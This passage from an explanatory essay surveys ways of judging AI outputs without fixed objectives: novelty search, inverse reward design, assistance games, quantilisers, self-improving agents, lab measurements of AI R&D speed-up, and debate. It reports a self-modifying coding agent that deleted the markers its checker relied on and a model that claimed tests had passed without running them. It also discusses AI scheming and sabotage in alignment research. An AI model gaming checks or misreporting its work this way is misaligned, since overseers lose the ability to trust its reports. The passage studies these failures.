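Their alternative, novelty search, starts with a population of simple programs, runs each one and describes its behaviour with a few numbers. A behaviour's novelty is its average distance to the k most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones:

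novelty = (d₁ + … + d_k)/k.

With k = 3, a behaviour at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2, and one at distances of 6, 7 and 8 has a novelty of 7. New programs are randomly changed copies of the most novel ones. Sufficiently novel behaviours also enter the archive, so a program that repeats one later has low novelty.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. The objective-driven search rewarded a robot for finishing near the goal. Novelty search rewarded a robot for finishing far from where others had finished. A third search chose parents at random.

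| Maze | Novelty | Objective | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed only a third as many attempts as objective-driven search. In the hard maze, robots had to move away from the goal before they could reach it, so rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested harder mazes, and in the hardest, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and objective-driven search in none.

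A critic can object that the description of behaviour still contains the objective. The robots' task was to reach a place, and Lehman and Stanley described each robot by the place where it finished. They accept that the measure "must be fitted to the domain". One of their results supports the objection. When two walls were removed, robots could wander into the empty space outside, where every new stopping place counted as novel, and novelty search did hardly better than objective-based search. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the original hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

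The description can be crude, though. Novelty search still solved the hard maze when it recorded only which of 16 squares a robot finished in, although it needed about three times as many attempts. It did about as well as before when it recorded 200 points along each robot's route. The designer therefore has to know roughly what kind of difference matters, which is less than knowing what success looks like or how to get there.

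The research group would find even this difficult. If it measured the distance between two suggestions by their wording, B could score well on novelty by rephrasing old ideas. To measure the distance between the ideas themselves, the group would need some view of which differences matter. Someone would also have to recognise a success, whereas in the maze a program checked whether the robot had reached the goal.

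### Asking a language model what is interesting

Some researchers have used a language model to judge which differences matter. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) trained a system to play a simple game of gathering materials and making tools. It included 15 tasks chosen as interesting, 90 boring ones (such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood), and 1,023 that the system could never complete.

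One version of the program practised tasks at random. Another favoured tasks on which its success rate was changing, which steered it away from impossible tasks but not boring ones. A third did the same but also used GPT-3 to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and cut the chance of practising the others to a thousandth.

| How the system chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
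|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By changing success rate | 55 | 9 |
| By changing success rate and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The third version learned more tasks overall, even though it rarely practised the boring ones. GPT-3's judgements worked nearly as well as the researchers' own list. But telling "make a pickaxe" from "collect seven pieces of wood" is much easier than telling a promising research direction from a dull one. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to tasks that a model generates. A language model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly different.

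Gangloff points out that exploring systems of this kind use a model's judgments of what is interesting without comparing them with what people select. The tests on mathematical theorems suggest that this comparison would be worthwhile, because AI graders identified important theorems fairly well but important definitions badly.

### Novel and learnable

Novelty alone is easy to produce, because random noise never repeats itself exactly. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore call a system open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error when predicting output T from the first t outputs.

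- The outputs are novel if, for any t and any later T, there is an even later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- The outputs are learnable if ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the past always makes a given output easier to predict.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition. Once the observer has learned how often each shade appears, no future picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the television fails the second condition, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones. AlphaGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, meets both conditions for human experts. Its moves surprised them, and studying its games improved their play.

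Whether a system meets the definition depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of new aircraft designs, an engineering student could learn a lot, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find none of them new. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, which is how the definition accounts for interest. They require the observer to make this choice before seeing the system, because otherwise almost anything could qualify.

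A system can meet both conditions and still be useless. It could produce ever more intricate theorems about a structure that nobody cares about, and each theorem could be surprising and make the next easier to follow. Hughes and colleagues want systems to produce things of value to people, but the two conditions don't guarantee that.

Evaluating systems for open-ended scientific discovery still requires a standard. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) uses an AI grader to give each claim one score from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supports it and another for how much understanding it adds to a basic analysis of the same data. The second score depends on a written description of what counts as adding understanding. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) instead uses an AI grader to match claims to a list of known patterns, such as monarch butterflies moving north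 between March and August. This is easier to check, but a correct discovery that isn't on the list earns no credit.

### Treating a stated objective as evidence

If the group does have a stated objective, B can ask why someone would have written it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect any, so a robot that takes her objective literally may drive through it. Inverse reward design treats the objective as evidence about what she wanted in the places she had in mind. Those places had no lava, so the robot can't tell from the omission whether she minds it.

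The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they are thinking about. For a given true objective, the probability of writing a particular stated objective is proportional to

e^(βU),

where U is the true value of the behaviour that the stated objective would produce in those situations. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true objective.

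Suppose the group tells B to finish experiments as soon as possible. The group may care only about time, or it may care about both time and money, with $50 counting as much as an hour. B initially gives each possibility a 50% probability and assumes that the group could have written either objective as its instruction.

When the group wrote the instruction, it ran everything on its own computers at no extra cost. Both instructions would have led to the same plan, so the choice between them is no evidence about money, and the probabilities stay at 50%. B then discovers that it could rent faster machines for $1,000 and save five hours. Renting is worth 5 hours if only time matters, and 5 − 20 = −15 hours if money matters too. The expected value is

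0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−15) = −5,

so B should not rent without asking.

Now suppose the same offer was already available when the group wrote the instruction. The time-only instruction would then have led B to rent, and the other instruction would not have. With β = 0.2, a group that cares only about time would write the time-only instruction with probability e¹/(e¹ + 1), or 73%. A group that also cares about money would write it with probability e⁻³/(e⁻³ + 1), or 5%. The probability that only time matters rises to about 94%, the expected value of renting is about 3.8 hours, and B should rent. The same instruction justifies opposite decisions in the two cases because the group wrote it with different situations in mind.

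Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule than maximizing expected value. Their robot samples possible true objectives, scores each route by the sampled objective under which it does worst, and chooses the route with the highest score. In simulations, this robot mostly avoided lava on a new map, even when it had no sensor for lava and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The method worked less well when the robot first sorted all terrain into familiar types, because it could mistake lava for the target. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar caution to language models by lowering the scores of answers that a reward model is unsure about.

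This kind of caution also rules out good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The worst-case rule also needs a baseline, because every option can look bad under some possible objective. In the example, the baseline is using the group's own computers, which is scored as zero.

The group would still have to supply a record of the situations it had in mind and a list of possible objectives that includes something close to the true one. If the group's real worry is that rented machines would expose private data, B's calculation won't account for it, because both objectives on B's list concern only time and money. The method also assumes that designers err in a simple way, but people may make the same mistake repeatedly.

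### Learning the objective from a person

B could also keep learning from the group as they work together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game. Only the person knows the objective, but both players earn the same reward from it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible objective and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the machine and the machine a reason to learn. The person can teach by choosing between two outputs or by correcting a draft.

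Early versions of assistance games worked only for tiny problems, usually with ten or fewer possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a setting with about 10^400 possible objectives, which is closer to the variety of things people might want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated rounds.

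To learn from a person's actions, the machine needs a model of how their wishes lead to those actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the machine should conclude from one action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. If the machine's model of the person is wrong, more observations can make it more confident in a false conclusion.

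Suppose B wants to know whether a member prefers reports with more results or more explanation. It starts with even odds and assumes that the member picks the preferred kind 80% of the time. The member chooses the results-heavy report five times in a row. Each choice multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, and B is 99.9% sure that the member prefers results. But the member was reading on a phone and always took the report with less text, so the choices contained no information about the preference, and B's confidence should have stayed at 50%.

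B could allow for this from the start. If it gave a 10% probability to the member always choosing the report with less text, whatever they preferred, its confidence would be 80% after five choices and fall to 52% after 20, because someone who follows a preference only 80% of the time would rarely make the same choice 20 times in a row. But this works only if someone includes that explanation in the model. A machine that is 99.9% sure also has little reason to ask the question that would reveal its mistake.

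The basic game also assumes that the person knows the objective. People may know a standard that nobody has stated, but if a member doesn't know how many mistakes an original idea is worth, B cannot learn the answer by watching. With several people, there may be no single objective. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems from voting theory then apply, and that people may act misleadingly to pull the machine towards their own preferences. They study games in which people first make choices that affect their own rewards, so that misleading the machine reduces those rewards.

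### Choosing from the top fraction

Another precaution, suggested by Goodhart's law, is to use the score without fully maximising it. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser that considers only ordinary actions.

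Let D(a) be the probability of action a in ordinary behaviour, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Actions below the top fraction have Q(a) = 0. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D, so the quantiliser divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

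expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (expected harm of ordinary behaviour)/q.

This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose B writes 1,000 plans in its usual way, and one of them would waste 1,000 hours, but the AI grader mistakenly gives it the highest score. Choosing a plan at random wastes one hour on average, and choosing the top-scoring plan wastes 1,000. Choosing at random from the top 10% selects the bad plan one time in 100, so it wastes 10 hours on average. That is ten times the waste of choosing from all the plans, which is the most the bound allows.

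The group gives up some quality in return. In the earlier model, where value and error are normally distributed with variance 1, a plan from the top 10% has an expected value of about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the best-scoring of 1,000. No method with the same limit on each action's probability can achieve a higher expected score. As *when to use quantilization* explains, the quantiliser already gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit permits.

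Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee can fail if the score leaves out large benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the ordinary plans include a safety check that saves 10 hours, the other half lack it and lose 10 hours to problems, and the score ignores both effects. The average harm is zero, but if plans without the check score higher, a quantiliser may choose only those and lose 10 hours every time.

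Carey also compared quantilisers with other methods in three simple simulated tasks, including a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball. In all three, quantilisers achieved more of what the designer wanted than systems trained to maximise the stated reward. They clearly beat simply imitating human players in only one task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the pinball game, where a theoretical guarantee applies.

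The bound also weakens when a system chooses repeatedly. If B quantilises each step of a plan separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three steps could become up to 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. The group would do better to have B write whole plans and quantilise once. The group would also have to resist lowering q whenever results look good. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

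*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a related method on robots, choosing randomly among 75 actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. The method helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more general reason for restraint. It proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, but that limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

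To choose q, the group must estimate how much harm ordinary plans do and decide how much it can accept. If ordinary plans waste one hour on average and the group can accept 20 hours, q should be at least 0.05. The group also needs a trustworthy source of ordinary plans. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to a learned imitation of trusted behaviour can fail, because the imitation may give some probability to things the trusted person would never do. It recommends a pessimistic imitator that avoids anything the trusted person might never do and asks for help when unsure, which takes up people's time.

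The same protection also limits how often a quantiliser chooses good but unusual ideas. If B's ordinary behaviour would produce its unusual lemma once in 100,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will choose it at most once in 10,000, however highly the grader scores it. Novelty search would favour the lemma because it is unlike earlier suggestions, but it would also favour a mistake that was equally unfamiliar.

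## AI systems that evaluate and build their successors

An assistant's output can also be another assistant. Suppose assistant B writes ten candidates for its successor, a test scores them, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes C, which then writes ten candidates for D. Every round needs a test of which candidate is better, and whatever the test gets wrong can end up in the system that writes the next candidates.

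The damage an error does depends on its source. In the earlier model, a score is the sum of value and error, both with variance 1. If candidates are on average as good as their parent, the best-scoring of ten, C, scores about 2.2 points above the parent, and about 1.1 of those points are real improvement. If the rest is luck, such as an easy set of questions, it disappears on a retest. But if the test wrongly rewards a lasting trait, such as padding answers, C keeps the trait and passes it on. If candidates vary as much in every round, ten rounds then raise the score by about 22 points, half of them from padding.

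The assistants may also help with grading, in which case C would judge D by standards the padding has already shaped. In their survey of training with little human supervision, Yang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines.

### Changing by proof and changing by experiment

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change helps. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that contains a mathematical description of its own code, its hardware and a utility function, which scores outcomes. The program searches for a proof that a rewrite is useful and makes the rewrite as soon as it finds one. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search. The program must also prove that switching now is better than searching longer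 for an alternative, so Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal.

The proof guarantees a gain in the utility function, which Schmidhuber's overview *2006* (2007) describes as "arbitrary" and "user-defined", but not that the function matches what the user cares about. The research group would have to turn "help us do good work" into a formula before the machine could start. If the formula counted only pages of results, as in the example of the ten-page reports, the machine might prove that removing the explanation was an improvement.

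In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test changes to an AI system by experiment instead of requiring proof that they will help, because in practice such proof is impossible for most changes. A tool for running tests, for example, may help one coding agent and confuse another. Their system starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system changes only the program, not the language model.

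In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. That agent reads the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then attempts ten tasks from the benchmark, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

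After 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues also tried the best agent from each run on the other benchmark.

| Benchmark used in the search | Benchmark used in the test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

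The agent developed on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent did far worse than the SWE-bench agent on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench agent also outperformed the initial agent when Zhang and colleagues gave both a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% and the initial agent scored 19.0%.

Part of the gain came from the search favoring systems whose scores overstated their ability. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search, the score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark it rose 16.5 points, so nearly a third of the first gain did not carry over, even to tasks of the same kind.

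Progress tapered off when the first agent made all the modifications, and a system that kept only its latest version also did worse. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, so a rule of accepting only improvements would have rejected those ancestors and their descendants. Lehman and Stanley's hard maze also required passing through lower-scoring positions to reach the goal.

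### An agent that disabled its own test

The design assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state, that a higher score on coding benchmarks means better coding, and that a system that codes better is also better at modifying itself. A further experiment shows how a score can fail to reflect its target.

When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had all passed, although it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of fixing this. Their program added special markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had faked a tool's output. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for using its tools and not faking their output.

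One agent scored 1.67 by detecting and removing some of the invented results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had stopped recording the markers that the checker needed to find invented results. Its instructions had said not to change them. The system had hidden the checking code from the agents while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

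Removing the markers scored higher than the honest partial solution, and the rule for choosing parents favours high scores. Any descendant that kept the change would also have evaded the check, however often it invented results. Zhang and colleagues could find the problem because they had kept every modification and could read this one. Schmidhuber's demand for proof would not have prevented it, because if the utility function were the checker's score, a machine could in principle prove that removing the markers was useful.

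Later systems change how parent agents are selected and what agents may modify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 40% and has offspring at 41% and 42%, while another scores 35% and has offspring at 48% and 50%. The original rule is more likely to select the first agent, while a clade measure ranks the second higher. The clade measure comes closer to capturing the ability to improve, but the descendants' scores still come from a benchmark. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed their method of choosing parents and maintaining the archive. An agent able to change that method could change how the system treats a low score.

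### How laboratories measure their own speed

The large developers already use AI to help build their next models, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it helps. Anthropic explains in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

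The published measurement uses AECI, the index that Kaplan compared with prediction loss. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The ratio also depends on the index's scale, which someone could stretch without changing any test results.

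METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The commenter nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had with its reasoning models in 2024. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks they matter less now. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

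Nobody has directly measured how much faster the researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it from the overall rate of capability growth, which comes from more computing power and better methods. If the two had contributed equally and only the methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra assumes that progress in methods depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and therefore rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate of that progress would then take nine times the labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates roughly ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty.

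Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The match is weak confirmation because METR (2026) had objected in May to Anthropic's use of a survey about its models. METR cited the small sample, the framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

These numbers matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Different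 analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, so a measurement of 1.97 could not have settled whether the speed-up had reached 2. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra concludes from METR's findings that it already has.

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities.

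The two statements are compatible. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, so AI could be helping a great deal even if the rate of progress is steady. Neither company can observe how fast it would have moved without AI. The findings about Anthropic and Google are also compatible, because they concern different companies.

### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

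An index built from benchmarks can also miss a slowdown in work that benchmarks don't cover. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) goes further, claiming a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards self-improving AI use verifiable tasks. When Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

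This is good evidence that the agents could not yet do such research to a publishable standard. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing that requires measurements from at least two dates. Reviewers also reject most papers by people, so it would help to know how human researchers would have done given the same question and time.

Some evidence suggests that skill carries over. Epoch AI found improvement on puzzles from a game it had never disclosed, and agents from the SWE-bench run improved on Polyglot. But those tasks also have checkable answers, so GDPval, where professionals judge the work, is a better test. The best model's share of wins and ties there rose from under half to about three-quarters, so models also improved at work that no program can grade. The professionals' instructions were detailed, however, and choosing a research question is a different sort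 of task.

Both sides can be right, because skill can carry over to open-ended tasks while the gap widens. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones. The open-ended rate has tripled, but the gap has doubled from 30 points to 60. Kapoor and colleagues' claim would be weakened if open-ended performance caught up, and strongest if it stayed flat while benchmark scores rose. Their plan to repeat the open-ended tests regularly should help to distinguish these cases. Such tests will matter more as the alternatives become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

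### Alignment research as the hard case

If AI speeds up the building of new systems, people will also want it to speed up alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. But alignment researchers disagree about what counts as progress. One may value a method that makes today's models behave better on a test, while another thinks the method will fail on any system clever enough to recognise the test. They can accept the same results and still disagree, because the method is meant to work on systthat nobody has built yet.

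In his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks there is a real chance that AI could safely take over alignment research, but many ways to fail. People might not be able to evaluate the research well enough to train AI to do it or to know whether to trust the results. An AI system might also scheme, meaning that it pursues its own goals and deliberately withholds effort or sabotages the work. Even with good evaluation and honest systems, there might not be enough time before much more powerful AI arrives.

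Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research from conceptual research. Researchers can check an experiment on whether a monitor catches bad behaviour much as they check other machine learning experiments. They have no such check for arguments about how a much more capable system would generalise from its training, and experts often disagree about them. He therefore suggests automating empirical work first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else, for example by developing better ways to detect deception or to help people find flaws in arguments.

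John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is less hopeful. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that disaster is more likely to come from what he calls "slop" than from scheming. In his scenario, a developer asks an early, fairly capable AI how to align a much stronger one. The AI produces a plan that looks good to its readers but doesn't solve the hard part of the problem. It doesn't have to intend any harm. The developer follows the plan and discovers the flaw only when the stronger system is already running.

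Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in 2022 that evaluating an answer is generally easier than producing one, so people could supervise research they couldn't do themselves. Wentworth denies that this holds in general, because a reviewer has to notice a flaw wherever it is, including where no one would think to look.

Even if Leike is right that evaluation is easier than generation, reviewers can still approve mostly unsound proposals when sound ones are rare. Suppose that one in 100 proposed solutions is sound, and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. For every 10,000 proposals, they accept 90 sound ones and 1,980 unsound ones, so only about 4% of the accepted proposals are sound. Having AI write ten times as many proposals doesn't change this share. If training the AI on the reviewers' approval makes its unsound proposals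 more convincing, so that 60% pass, the share falls to 1.5%. If a better method of review lets only 1% of them pass, it rises to 48%.

People write plausible but worthless research too, and science has made progress anyway. Defenders of automation can add that AI gives reviewers new tools, such as unlimited second opinions. But scientists usually correct their mistakes through later experiments, and Wentworth worries about a case in which the decisive experiment comes too late.

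### Debate and other help for weaker judges

Debate is the best-known proposal for reducing the share of bad answers that evaluators accept. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. For example, one copy of a model might defend a 50-page plan while another copy attacks an assumption on page 31. They argue over that assumption until the judge has only a small question to decide, such as whether a cited paper reports a certain result.

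Debate can fail when a false argument is long and tangled. An honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say which of a thousand steps contains the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other gives a probability for each. The second system can then express doubt about the argument without locating the exact error. The paper proves that honest debaters can succeed without vastly more computation than their opponents, but only for arguments that remain convincing when the probabilities change slightly.

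Experiments with language models have mostly used questions whose answers the researchers already know. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for judges that were weaker language models. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that the true answer was easier to argue for.

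How well a weak AI system can supervise a stronger one depends heavily on the task. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled such supervision, either directly or through a chain of intermediate systems. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead normally wins about 91% of the time. With a 400-point gap between the systems, supervision succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time when the weaker system had to find a weakness hidden in code. An unaided weak judge can also get worse as training continues, as the weak grader did in the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

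Researchers test debate on questions with known answers so they can tell whether it has helped the judge or merely persuaded them. If debate changes a judge's mind about an unsolved question, nobody can tell whether the new verdict is better. Hiding a story from the judge creates an artificial gap in knowledge and still lets researchers check the verdict, but in alignment research nobody has the answers to check against.

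Researchers could plant known errors in real alignment proposals and see whether debate helps judges find them, much as Rosu and Wang planted bad behaviour for their auditor to discover. This would measure how often judges accept proposals with flaws that people know how to invent, but Wentworth fears flaws that nobody has thought of.

Debate is also less useful when people disagree about the standard for judging an output. If one member of the research group values experiments on current models and another cares only about much stronger models, both may fully understand the debate, agree on every fact in it, and still vote for different sides.
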